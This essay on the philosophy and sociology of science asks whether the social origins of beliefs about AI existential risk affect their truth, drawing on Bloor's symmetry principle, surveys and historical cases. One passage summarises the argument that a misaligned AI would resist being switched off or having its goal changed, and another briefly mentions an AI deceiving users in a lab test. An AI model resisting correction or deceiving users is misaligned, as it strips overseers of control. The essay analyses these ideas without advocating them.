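# The symmetry principle and whether the social origins of AI risk beliefs bear on their truth

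## The belief, its social explanations and the genetic fallacy

Many people now believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause human extinction or a lasting loss of human control (the "AI risk belief"). Some critics dispute this belief on technical grounds. Others explain it socially, tracing it to a subculture around San Francisco, the money of a few donors, the commercial interest of AI companies, or a picture of the future that engineers share. Such an explanation becomes an *argument from social origin* when the critic concludes from it that the belief is less justified or less likely to be true. Believers often answer that this is the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of inferring that a belief is true or false merely from its origin. Sociologists of science who follow the *symmetry principle* instead look for the same types of cause behind both true and false beliefs.

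### Heaven's argument about AGI

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) makes an argument from social origin about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, which is one of his complaints. He criticizes the whole idea, including both the promised utopia and the predicted catastrophe.

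Much of the essay, which ran in MIT Technology Review, is history. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a name for a book on humanlike machine intelligence, and a former employee, Shane Legg, suggested "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Legg later cofounded the AI company DeepMind and used the term there. He told Heaven that in the early 2000s talk of AGI put a person on "the lunatic fringe". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AGI will very probably be a catastrophe, cofounded a small research institute that had early funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky also reportedly introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out Yudkowsky's concerns in *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk read.

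Heaven then compares AGI with conspiracy theories. These need a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future that believers reach by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation, and he finds all three in talk about AGI. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, for example, they postponed their forecasts and kept believing. Finally, he argues that the idea of AGI most benefits the heads of the AI companies.

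From all this he concludes that AGI is a myth, a "fever dream" that took hold because it appealed to deep-seated beliefs. He writes that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that he does not mean to dismiss the field's results. He also argues that nobody knew how to build AGI and that intelligence is not a single quantity that more data or computing power can raise. These reasons are first-order evidence, meaning evidence about the matter itself, and they would be just as strong if the idea had begun in a government laboratory. Without them, the argument is that the idea deserves much less belief than it gets because it began on the fringe, spread through a few well-connected people, has followers who explain away failed predictions, and enriches its promoters.

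The premise about failed predictions comes closest to supporting that conclusion, because it concerns how believers handle evidence. If people would keep a belief whatever happened, it is poorly justified, wherever they got it. But a sensible forecaster might also move a predicted date after one weak product. Heaven also acknowledges that the believers may be right.

### Four claims in one belief

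AGI is only a part of the AI risk belief, which combines four claims:

1. AI will reach very high capability.
2. Such an AI may pursue aims that its makers did not intend.
3. People may fail to correct it.
4. The harm could be human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning that connects them. It starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. An AI with a badly stated goal would likewise pursue what it was told to rather than what people wanted. Whatever its final goal, it would be more likely to achieve it by staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping that goal unchanged. Philosophers call this tendency for different final goals to lead to the same intermediate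 ones *instrumental convergence*. The argument also uses an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would become better at improving it and might quickly surpass human ability. When users noticed that such an AI was doing the wrong thing and tried to switch it off or change its goal, it would have a reason to resist, and if it could out-plan and out-persuade them, it would probably succeed.

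A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, supposes for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligent system, but she does not believe it would be indifferent to human values. She is rejecting the second claim, and Heaven's history of the term AGI has no bearing on it. Someone else might expect an AI to escape correction but do limited damage. A person could also reject the second claim and still fear extinction, since Swoboda and colleagues describe a separate path in which malicious people use an obedient AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

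An example shows how an argument from social origin could affect the belief. The probability that all four things happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. With invented figures of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.10. A reader whom Heaven persuades to halve the first figure gets 0.05 instead. That is a real change, but she may still keep the belief, since it says only that AI *may* do these things. The product excludes the misuse path, so her total probability of extinction from AI could be higher.

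### Who holds the belief

The best-known public expression of the belief is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, issued in 2023. It described the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bill Gates and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

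Later warnings have been more urgent. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Because people choose whether to sign statements, a long list of names shows that some employees hold the belief, but not how common it is within the companies.

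That requires surveys, and they measure different things. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described the newest survey of AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a policy preference, and a researcher could want a slowdown because of fraud or lost jobs while thinking the idea of extinction absurd.

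In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean three times the median implies that a minority gave far higher figures than the rest. The same paper shows that estimates vary widely with who is asked. Among people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard, the mean was 50.5% before the event began, although differences in wording, answer format and date may account for some of the gap.

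For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. These findings are compatible with the 2023 result, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about criminals. A question about the greatest worry cannot distinguish that person from one who thinks the chance is zero. The answers also date from June and July 2024, two years before the employees' statement.

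O'Donovan and colleagues object in return that the earlier survey hid respondents' uncertainty by demanding probabilities, and they point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. The second point is a small argument from social origin, and it depends on the first for its force, because a sponsor's interests matter to a survey's result if they affect the questions, the sample or the analysis. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis. If he is right, the 5% is much better evidence about what researchers believe than about AI.

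Most Americans now hold the belief. The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for *Politico* in mid-September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% offered a social explanation, that the warnings are marketing. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on an October poll about policy, in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast and about eight in ten said it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

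The public also separates the component claims to some extent. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% of respondents thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. So at least a tenth of respondents thought the first outcome was likely but not the second.

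### Cause, justification and truth

These figures don't show whether the believers are right. Why people hold a belief, whether they are justified in holding it, and whether it is true are three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. A gambler who is sure a horse will win because he likes its name has a true belief if it wins, but no justification for it. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, gives the example of William Paley, a theologian who died four years before Darwin was born. Paley believed that an intelligent designer had made living things, which was false but understandable given what anyone then knew.

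The name "genetic fallacy" dates from 1934, when the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used it for two mistakes. The first is mistaking a logical order for a temporal one, as when a writer concludes that the simplest form of religion or government must have been the earliest. The second is supposing that the actual history of a science, an art or an institution can replace a logical analysis of its structure. Present usage comes from the second mistake and is simpler. Srinivasan defines the fallacy as the false supposition that a belief's origin *generally* entails its truth or falsity. Her example is Xenophanes, who said that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses, meaning that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies out of vanity. Even if he was right about why the Greeks believed this, their gods might still have looked human.

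The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. For example, a belief that someone got from an all-knowing being who never lies is true because of its origin. Real sources are seldom that reliable, so a belief's origin can usually affect, at most, how justified a person is in holding it.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, made a related distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). How someone arrived at a theory belongs to the *context of discovery*, while whether the theory is justified belongs to the *context of justification*, and answering the first question does not answer the second. Reichenbach had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and moved to Istanbul. The Nazis were then condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, and according to Srinivasan, who follows the historical work of Ronald Giere, he apparently drew the distinction to counter them.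 This history makes the distinction attractive, but as Srinivasan notes with some amusement, Reichenbach's own standard implies that it cannot make the distinction correct.

Suppose a stage hypnotist makes a woman believe that her neighbour stole her bicycle. A week later she watches a recording of the session. She has no other reason to suspect the neighbour, and the hypnotist, who knew nothing about him, would have planted the same belief if the neighbour were innocent. She should stop believing it. But the recording is not evidence that the neighbour is innocent, so her suspicion should fall only to whatever level was reasonable before the show, which need not be zero.

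Suppose a mathematician dreams that a theorem is true, wakes up, and writes a proof that her colleagues check line by line. Dreams are a bad guide to mathematics, but anyone who has followed the proof can ignore the dream. If she had never found a proof, the dream would be her only grounds for believing the theorem, and its unreliability would count heavily. So we should reject both the rule that origins always matter, which would throw out the proven theorem, and the rule that they never matter, which would let the woman who accused her neighbour go on doing so.

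The AI risk belief lies somewhere between the two cases. Anyone can inspect the steps that Swoboda and colleagues set out, but those steps are forecasts and fall well short of a proof, so even careful readers lean on the judgement of people they trust. Most respondents to an opinion poll presumably lean on it almost entirely. For such a belief, four questions decide how much an argument from social origin is worth:

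- Does the evidence bear out the causal story?
- Is the cause truth-sensitive, that is, would it have been less likely to produce the belief if the belief were false?
- Does the belief rest on testimony, or on an argument that others can check?
- Does the same story apply to the rival belief?

Heaven does fairly well on the first, since much of his history comes from interviews with the people who took part in it. His essay also includes a challenge on the last. David Krueger, an AI researcher, expects AGI in about five years. When Heaven suggested to him that this sounded like an article of faith, Krueger replied that Heaven had it backwards, and that the people relying on faith were those who were sure AGI would not come.

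## What the symmetry principle demands

Krueger, replying to Heaven, treats disbelief in AGI as something that also needs explaining. People seldom look for explanations of opinions they share. Boudry and Pigliucci, in *Vindicating Science*, point out that nobody wonders why a neighbour believes that coal is black. If he believes that Elvis is alive, we ask who told him and start to talk about his upbringing, his friends or the websites he reads. Until the 1970s most scholars who wrote about science had the same habit, and the symmetry principle was a reaction against it.

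### Social causes for errors only

The sociologist Karl Mannheim went part way towards symmetry in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). Political writers had long used the concept of ideology to discredit their opponents by tracing the opponents' views to their place in society. As Mannheim's critic Max Horkheimer described the change in *A New Concept of Ideology* (1930), the concept stops being a party weapon and becomes a general tool of research once a writer admits that his own standpoint has social causes too. But Mannheim exempted mathematics and natural science. He thought that social position shapes what people know about history, politics and culture, but that the statement that twice two is four bears no trace of who first made it.

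In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos divided the history of science into an internal part, which a historian can reconstruct as rational by some theory of scientific method, and an external part, which consists of psychological and social circumstances. He gave priority to the internal part. In the version that his editors later reprinted in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, external history is "irrelevant for the understanding of science". Elsewhere in that book, he gives an example in which a theory predicts that a loaded thread will break, and observers report that it did not. Lakatos jokes that one way to save the theory is to suppose that the thread did break, but that the professor's revolutionary assistants failed to see it because he was a bourgeois liberal. He uses politics to explain a mistaken observation but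 offers no political explanation of a correct one.

Larry Laudan, another philosopher, turned the habit into a rule, which he called the *arationality assumption*. It says that sociologists may explain a belief if and only if its rational merits cannot explain it. Under this rule, a social explanation disparages a belief by implying that good reasons don't account for it. A reader who accepts the rule, perhaps without having heard of Laudan, will take a history like Heaven's as a sign that the believers had no good reasons.

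### Bloor's four tenets

David Bloor rejected the rule in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He worked at the University of Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, whose first job was to teach science students about society. According to *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor had studied mathematics, philosophy and experimental psychology, while his colleagues Barry Barnes and Steven Shapin had been a research chemist and a biologist. They wanted to explain scientific belief by its causes, as scientists explain other things. Bloor called the project the strong programme and gave it four tenets, reproduced in the SOCI 325 lecture slides *The ‘strong programme’ and scientific anti-realism*.

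The first is *causality*: sociologists should study the conditions that bring about belief. Bloor immediately added that non-social causes "will cooperate in bringing about belief". An astronomer reports a new comet both because its light reached her telescope and because her teachers taught her to tell a comet from a smudge on the lens. Readers often miss this qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), for example, describes Barnes, Shapin and the sociologist Harry Collins as arguing that social factors determined scientific judgement. Bloor told Briatte that it was "completely indefensible" to read the strong programme as saying that evidence does not influence scientists.

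*Impartiality* means explaining both true and false beliefs, rational and irrational ones, and successes and failures. *Symmetry* adds that the same types of cause should explain both sides. A historian could be impartial without being symmetrical if he explained Galileo's opinions by what Galileo saw through his telescope, and his critics' opinions by their piety. To be symmetrical, he would also have to ask what the critics saw when they looked, and what Galileo stood to gain from his patrons.

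The last tenet, *reflexivity*, is that sociologists must be able to explain their own beliefs in the same way. Otherwise, Bloor wrote, sociology would be a standing refutation of its own theories.

### Equal curiosity

Barnes and Bloor put the idea more boldly in 1982. Their *equivalence postulate*, which Future Based quotes, is that all beliefs are "on a par" with respect to "the causes of their credibility", meaning whatever leads people to accept them. A child today believes that the earth goes round the sun because her teacher told her so, and a child in 1400 believed that the sun goes round the earth for the same reason. The two beliefs are on a par in this sense, though only the first is true.

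Bloor said in the interview that the principle demands equal curiosity about all beliefs, and that critics had misread the Edinburgh sociologists as saying that all beliefs are equally valid. He added that the principle presupposes a division of beliefs into true and false, since otherwise there would be nothing to treat symmetrically. An analyst can therefore follow it as a *methodological relativist*, someone who studies why people hold a belief while setting aside whether it is true, without denying that it is true or false. Bloor reserves the word "knowledge" for what a group collectively endorses, so a sociologist can describe the "knowledge" of a past community without agreeing with it.

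Bloor and Barnes are relativists in a further sense. They deny that any knowledge is absolute and hold that standards of rationality are specific to a time and place. An analyst can use their method without accepting this relativism.

Collins went further than Bloor, advising sociologists to write as if the material world had no more influence on scientific opinion than a fire has on the pictures people see in its flames. Bloor calls this methodological idealism and disagrees with it. An analyst who followed Collins in studying a disputed technology would not count the technology's actual performance among the causes of people's beliefs about it.

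### Truth, rationality and types of cause

Laudan complained that Bloor's principle combined several claims. According to Feher (1996), Laudan distinguished three kinds of symmetry: between true and false beliefs, between rational and irrational ones, and between successful and unsuccessful ones.

For forecasts, symmetry about truth is hard to deny. If AI causes a catastrophe in 2040, that catastrophe cannot have caused anyone's belief in 2026. Only things that already exist can shape that belief, such as test results, arguments, friends and salaries. These also influence people whose forecasts will turn out wrong. Some of these causes may still be truth-sensitive, since a worrying test result may be more likely in a world heading for disaster.

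Symmetry about rationality is a stronger requirement, because reasoning is itself a cause. Laudan objected that people who think a belief through arrive at it differently from people who don't. Feher replies that almost everybody has some reason for what they believe. Her example, taken from the philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith, is a man who believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. He has reasoned, though badly. People also change their minds about which reasons are bad. Galileo dismissed as occultism Kepler's theory that the moon's attraction causes the tides, and preferred his own theory, which nobody would defend today. A historian who followed Laudan would have explained Kepler's belief socially while it looked irrational, and would then have needed a new type of explanation once it looked sensible, although nothing about Kepler had changed.

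This is a good argument for not sorting beliefs into rational and irrational before studying them, but it does not prove that reasoning plays an equal part in all of them. The woman whom the hypnotist made suspicious of her neighbour had no reason for her suspicion, and an analyst should be able to find that out.

How much the principle demands also depends on what "same types of cause" means. The demand is easy to meet and means little if "social" counts as one type, but nobody could meet it if "a grant from a particular donor" counts as a type. A workable reading is that the analyst draws up one list of possible causes and looks for all of them on both sides. The desire for a good reputation would be on the list. The philosopher David Hull argued in 1988 that this desire keeps scientists honest, since a cheat who is found out loses grants and collaborators. As the Stanford Encyclopedia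 notes, it also tempts scientists to cheat when they don't expect to be found out. So the same type of cause helps to explain both accurate reports and fraudulent ones. The findings can still be lopsided, because a cause on the list may turn out to have influenced only one side.

### Pearson, Yule and the measurement of association

Philosophers at first rejected Bloor's programme partly on the grounds that no empirical studies supported it. Shapin answered that charge in 1982, as *Sociological Studies and Philosophical Studies* recounts. One study available by then, by the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie, examined a quarrel between two statisticians, Karl Pearson and his former student George Udny Yule. Pearson was a founder of modern statistics and a committed eugenicist, who wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children. Both wanted a single number for how closely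 two yes-or-no attributes go together, such as vaccination against smallpox and recovery from it.

Yule's measure, which he called *Q*, uses only the four counts in such a table. Let *a* be the vaccinated patients who recovered, *b* the vaccinated who died, *c* the unvaccinated who recovered and *d* the unvaccinated who died. Then

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Q is 0 when vaccination makes no difference and 1 if, for example, no vaccinated patient dies. In the Sheffield epidemic of 1887–88 the counts were 3,951, 200, 278 and 274, which gives 0.90. Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, admitted that he had simply written down an expression that met his conditions, without deriving it. He thought its great merit was that Q does not change if the number of vaccinated patients doubles while the death rates stay the same. How many people had been vaccinated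 depended on how actively the authorities enforced the law, and he did not want this to affect the result.

For his measure, the *tetrachoric coefficient*, Pearson assumed that immunity and the severity of an attack both vary continuously and together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. A cut through the immunity scale separates the vaccinated from the unvaccinated, and a cut through the severity scale separates those who died from those who survived. The two cuts divide the bell into four parts, and the coefficient is the correlation at which the sizes of these parts match the four counts in the table. *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) gives a coefficient of 0.6 for a London epidemic of 1893. Yule's formula gives 0.80 for the same patients.

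Yule thought the assumption absurd in such cases, because those who had died of smallpox were "all equally dead". Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied in 1913 with almost 200 angry pages. They said recovery and death were a rough measure of how severe the attack had been, and asked whether Yule looked upon death "as the addition of one unit to recovery".

MacKenzie explained both positions by what each man wanted statistics for. Pearson wanted to show that people inherit ability and temperament as strongly as they inherit height. He could measure height in inches and calculate an ordinary correlation between brothers, but teachers could only sort their pupils' abilities into classes. He needed a coefficient for classes that he could compare directly with a correlation for inches. The tetrachoric coefficient allows that comparison if its assumption holds, but Q does not. Yule had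 no eugenic programme and worked on practical questions such as poor relief and vaccination, for which a simple measure with few assumptions was good enough. MacKenzie also connected eugenics with the interests of the professional middle class, whose standing depended on educated ability. *Hereditary Genius*, the London Review of Books' sceptical review of his 1981 book on the subject, quotes his central claim that eugenics affected the content of the statisticians' work as well as motivating it.

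The causal story is plausible but not certain. A tool can suit a purpose without having been made for it. Pearson ran separate laboratories for biometry and eugenics and stressed how differently they worked. When he introduced the coefficient in 1900, one of his main examples was smallpox, which has little to do with breeding. The link to social class is weaker still, since two men are a small sample for inferring the interests of a class.

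Even if MacKenzie is right about the causes, he leaves open which measure was better. Yule wrote that several coefficients were "legitimate" and that one should choose between them by simplicity and ease of use. Ekström tries to settle the dispute mathematically by comparing the tetrachoric coefficient with *phi*, another coefficient Yule discussed. *Phi* is the ordinary correlation between two attributes when each is coded as 0 or 1. If the row and column totals of the table are fixed, each coefficient can be converted into the other, and both are zero at the same point. He concludes that the choice between them makes little difference.

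That is reassuring for a single table, but Pearson and Yule both wanted to compare tables, and in practice the totals differ. The data in Yule's paper show what then happens:

| Smallpox patients | Recovery rate of vaccinated minus unvaccinated | Share vaccinated among survivors minus among the dead | Q | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 0.448 | 0.512 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Leicester | 0.110 | 0.491 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
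| Homerton and Fulham | 0.358 | 0.466 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The association was stronger in Leicester than in the Homerton and Fulham hospitals when measured by Q, but much weaker when measured by phi. The Leicester epidemic was mild, and 88% of even the unvaccinated recovered, so vaccination could not have raised the recovery rate by more than 12 percentage points. Whether a measure should allow for this limit depends on what one wants to know, and the attributes determine whether Pearson's bell curve is a reasonable assumption. His eugenics has no bearing on either question, and psychologists who reject eugenics still use his coefficient.

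### Explanation without exposure

MacKenzie explained Pearson's and Yule's preferences in the same way, by their aims and circumstances. A reader may still take him to have exposed Pearson, because eugenics now has a terrible reputation. But if such an explanation were enough to discredit a measure, it would discredit both men's measures, along with every other accepted result that a sociologist explained this way. The tenet of reflexivity would extend this to MacKenzie's own conclusions. An analyst who keeps to symmetry therefore cannot discredit a belief just by showing that its cause was social. He has to show something more specific about that cause.

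Sometimes he can. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism as a case of fraud. Ambition may well help explain what Wakefield did, but it also drives scientists whose results are sound. His paper should be rejected because he misreported his evidence.

### A symmetrical study of AI risk beliefs

Suppose two AI researchers trained in the same laboratory and read the same papers. One now puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%, and the other finds the idea silly. Someone who agrees with one of them might credit that researcher's view to good reasoning and explain the other's by social or financial influences, such as the worried researcher's friends or the skeptic's stock options. An investigator following the symmetry principle would ask both about their friends, their money, their training,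 the arguments they have read and what they have seen AI systems do. The investigator would also ask about each part of the AI risk belief separately, because a person may expect very capable AI for one reason and doubt that people could correct it for another.

Heaven's history covers only the believers, but Legg's remark about the "lunatic fringe" suggests also asking why everyone else was unconcerned. If young researchers once avoided the subject because it would have hurt their careers, that pressure kept unconcern going whether or not there was anything to worry about. Similarly, 97% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents did not name existential risk as their greatest worry, and their answers need explaining as much as those of the 3% who did.

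The list of causes should include the systems themselves, which became far more capable between that 2024 survey and the AI company employees' warning of July 2026. An analyst who followed Collins would have to attribute any growth in worry during those two years only to social causes. Under Bloor's first tenet, she could ask how much of it came from watching the systems improve and how much from watching colleagues become alarmed.

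She would have to ask herself the same questions. Sociologists also have funders, colleagues and reputations to consider, and taking the risk of extinction seriously may be as awkward in some university departments as laughing at it is in parts of San Francisco.

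## Whether explaining a scientific belief socially discredits it

In the early nineteenth century many members of Edinburgh's rising middle class took up phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of a skull reveals its owner's character. Phrenologists divided the mind into about 30 innate faculties and gave each its own organ in the brain. They believed that stronger faculties had larger organs and that the skull followed the brain's contours. Kusch, in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, retells Steven Shapin's 1979 explanation of why the doctrine appealed to the middle class, who were gaining as commerce displaced the old aristocracy. A mind with 30 faculties instead of the traditional six made a greater variety of professions look natural, and an innate faculty for comparing oneself with others made competition look natural too.

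The phrenologists were wrong that the shape of the skull reveals character, but they were the first to recognise that the brain's grey and white matter have different functions, and they noticed that most of the brain consists of fibres. Shapin's social explanation covers the whole doctrine, so anyone who thinks it discredits the claim about skulls has to explain why it doesn't also discredit the claims about grey and white matter.

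### Papineau's question

The philosopher David Papineau asked in the title of a 1988 paper, "Does the Sociology of Science Discredit Science?" He thought the answer depended on what makes a belief justified. On the view he called Cartesian, a belief is justified only if the believer is aware of good reasons for it. Papineau's Cartesian also defines good reasoning by how scientists think, and treats truth as whatever good reasoning leads to. If a sociologist finds political interests in the thinking of successful scientists, the Cartesian has no other standard by which to defend science, so she has to conclude that it is discredited.

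Papineau preferred *naturalized epistemology*, which counts a belief as justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces a high proportion of true beliefs. The believer need not know how the process works. In *Science and Truth*, he also defends reliability as a more sensible standard for knowledge than certainty. A reliable process can include people with unattractive motives. Boudry and Pigliucci point out that scientists rarely refute their own favourite hypotheses, but rivals who would enjoy humiliating them will try.

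Papineau set a limit to this defence. He accepted that science would be unreliable if *only* social factors produced its beliefs, but he thought the sociologists' case studies had not shown that this was so. Boudry and Pigliucci agree that a theory that won for purely sociological reasons would be in serious trouble. To discredit a belief with a social explanation, a critic must therefore show that social causes produced it almost entirely. Shapin did not try to show this even about phrenology. He thought the phrenologists were also curious about the brain and looked at it closely.

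### Same causes, different reliability

In 2005 Tim Lewens argued that scientific realists can accept all four of Bloor's tenets. Scientific realists think that successful scientific theories are at least roughly true of a world independent of our minds. In Lewens's example, two people with equally good eyesight each look into a room. One room is ordinary, and the other is an Ames room, which is built crooked so that it looks square from one spot. Both people believe they see a square room. The same processes in the eye and brain explain both beliefs, but only the belief about the ordinary room is true and, in Lewens's view, justified.

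He said similarly that the reliability of believing what one hears depends on how many people in the neighbourhood tell the truth. Two AI researchers might both have picked up their opinions about extinction from colleagues over lunch. A sociologist could give the same type of explanation for both opinions, even if one was much better founded because the colleagues it came from knew more. Learning that a researcher got her opinion at lunch doesn't show how much her colleagues knew.

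Kusch accepts that social explanations don't automatically discredit science, but he denies that reliability is simply a natural fact. Suppose a man believes he is looking at a barn because it looks like one from the road. His county has ten barns and one fake barn front, so judging by appearance is right about 91% of the time. In the surrounding province, which has ten barns and ninety fakes, it is right 10% of the time. Kusch concludes that the method has no reliability until somebody chooses which group of cases to count.

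That is right, but it leaves less room for convention than he suggests. Once the man has chosen the county, no agreement among its inhabitants can change the number of fakes. The choice of comparison does matter for AI. Heaven compares believers in AGI with conspiracy theorists, who have a poor record. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* might prefer a comparison with other engineers who warned about systems they were building. A critic who calls the believers unreliable should be able to defend her choice of comparison.

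### Whether the electron belongs in the explanation

Lewens did object to one part of Bloor's method. The physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft disagreed over whether electric charges smaller than the electron's exist. Bloor granted that Millikan was basically right and that electrons had helped to cause his belief. But electrons had also affected Ehrenhaft's experiments, so Bloor wrote that the electron "drops out of the story" and that a historian must look elsewhere to explain why the two men differed.

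Lewens replied with an example in which Bigfoot is hiding in a cave. Jim goes in and sees him while John sleeps outside. Any explanation of why only Jim believes that Bigfoot is there must include Bigfoot. Lewens thought that scientific communities often disagree because one has similarly encountered a part of the world that the other has not.

Nick Tosh drew a harsher conclusion, that nobody can consistently follow the strong programme and also accept that scientific knowledge exists. The existence of electrons can help explain a true belief in them, but no similar fact can help explain Ehrenhaft's belief in smaller charges, because there are none. True and false beliefs therefore need different explanations. Tosh added that differences between Millikan's and Ehrenhaft's experiments explain their different conclusions only if one assumes that the electron has roughly the charge Millikan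 reported.

Jeff Kochan defended the sociologists. In his view, a historian who asks how people came to believe in electrons can't use electrons to answer the question, since that takes for granted the belief she is studying. Kochan's *Contrastive Explanation and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge* (2010) argues that the realists, rather than the sociologists, restrict the explanations open to historians.

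Kusch tries to settle the matter by changing the Bigfoot story so that neither man has seen the creature. Both have examined the same droppings, and Jim thinks Bigfoot left them while John has another theory. Even if Jim is right, Bigfoot can't explain why they disagree. Kusch says the physicists were in the same position, since they shared their data and even recalculated each other's results. The original cave story is no problem for the sociologists either, because Barnes and Bloor wrote in 1982 that historians must allow for any "differential exposure to reality".

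This seems a good answer for two people looking at the same data. It does not cover why physicists in general later sided with Millikan, and further measurements may be a large part of that explanation. Boudry and Pigliucci make this point about Darwin. He worked hard to recruit allies, and his theory would have spread more slowly if he hadn't, but it also helped that he was right about common ancestry and that the evidence kept accumulating.

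Kochan's warning has more force when a question is still open. A historian can't explain belief in AI risk by the danger itself, or treat it as a delusion, without assuming an answer to whether the danger is real. She can still look for a connection between the belief and the facts. Tosh, in correspondence with Kusch, gave the example of a man who knows that it will rain tomorrow. Today's weather causes both his belief and the rain, although the rain doesn't cause the belief. Similarly, features of present AI systems might cause both a researcher's worry and a later disaster. People on both sides could investigate whether they do.

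### Reasons that have social causes

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian objected to applying the symmetry principle to rationality. He thought symmetry about truth was harmless, since good evidence sometimes leads people to false beliefs, as it did Paley. But if a belief is irrational, something other than the believer's evidence must explain why he holds it. A historian who has to explain rational beliefs by the same type of cause must then leave evidence out of those explanations too. It would follow that nobody ever believes anything because of the evidence, including people who find Bloor's case studies convincing.

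Bloor's defenders can reply that he kept reasons in the explanation. He held that reasons cause beliefs and that society makes them count as reasons. An observation supports a theory only together with background assumptions, and scientists learn many of these from their teachers. If an AI system deceived its users in a laboratory test, one group of researchers might take this as a sign of dangerous aims, and another might blame the artificial set-up. Both groups would be responding to the evidence in ways they had learned from colleagues.

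In some places Bloor went further, writing that rational causes are "really nothing more than a species of social causes". Shahryari (2021), in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, argues that Bloor then has no grounds for his complaint against philosophers like Lakatos. Bloor was committed to three claims:

1. An explanation is asymmetrical if it uses different types of cause for rational and irrational beliefs.
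2. Explaining rational beliefs by reasons and irrational ones by social causes is asymmetrical.
3. Reasons and social causes are the same type of thing.

The first two imply that reasons and social causes are different types of thing, which contradicts the third. If the third is true, Lakatos was using social causes all along and did nothing asymmetrical.

Shahryari offers two repairs. Bloor could say that reasons and social causes belong to different levels of explanation, and that Lakatos used the deeper level only to explain errors. Or he could say that social factors are only part of what a reason is. The second repair gives up less, and it fits Bloor's admission that non-social causes also help produce belief. Either repair makes it harder to argue against a belief from its social origin. If reasons are entirely social, a critic can't tell whether a person has good reasons for her belief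 just from the fact that it has social causes. If reasons are only partly social, the critic still has to examine the part that isn't.

Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, accepts that standards of rationality are social and differ between communities, but rejects symmetry because, she argues, it hides how people come to hold their beliefs. In her example, she glances out of her window one morning and believes that there is a bird on the sill. The next day she considers that she was wide awake, the sun was out, nothing blocked her view and she heard the bird chirp, so she concludes that her belief was reliable and endorses it. Her belief is the same on both days, but a commitment to standards of evidence helps to cause it only on the second. On her assumptions both causes are social, but describing them only as "social" leaves out this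 important difference.

This objection does not refute the symmetry principle if the principle is only a rule about where to look. But anyone who reads it that way accepts Freedman's main point, that what the investigator finds may differ greatly from one believer to another. An inquiry into AI risk beliefs would have to record who had checked the arguments and who had only repeated them.

### The programme applied to itself

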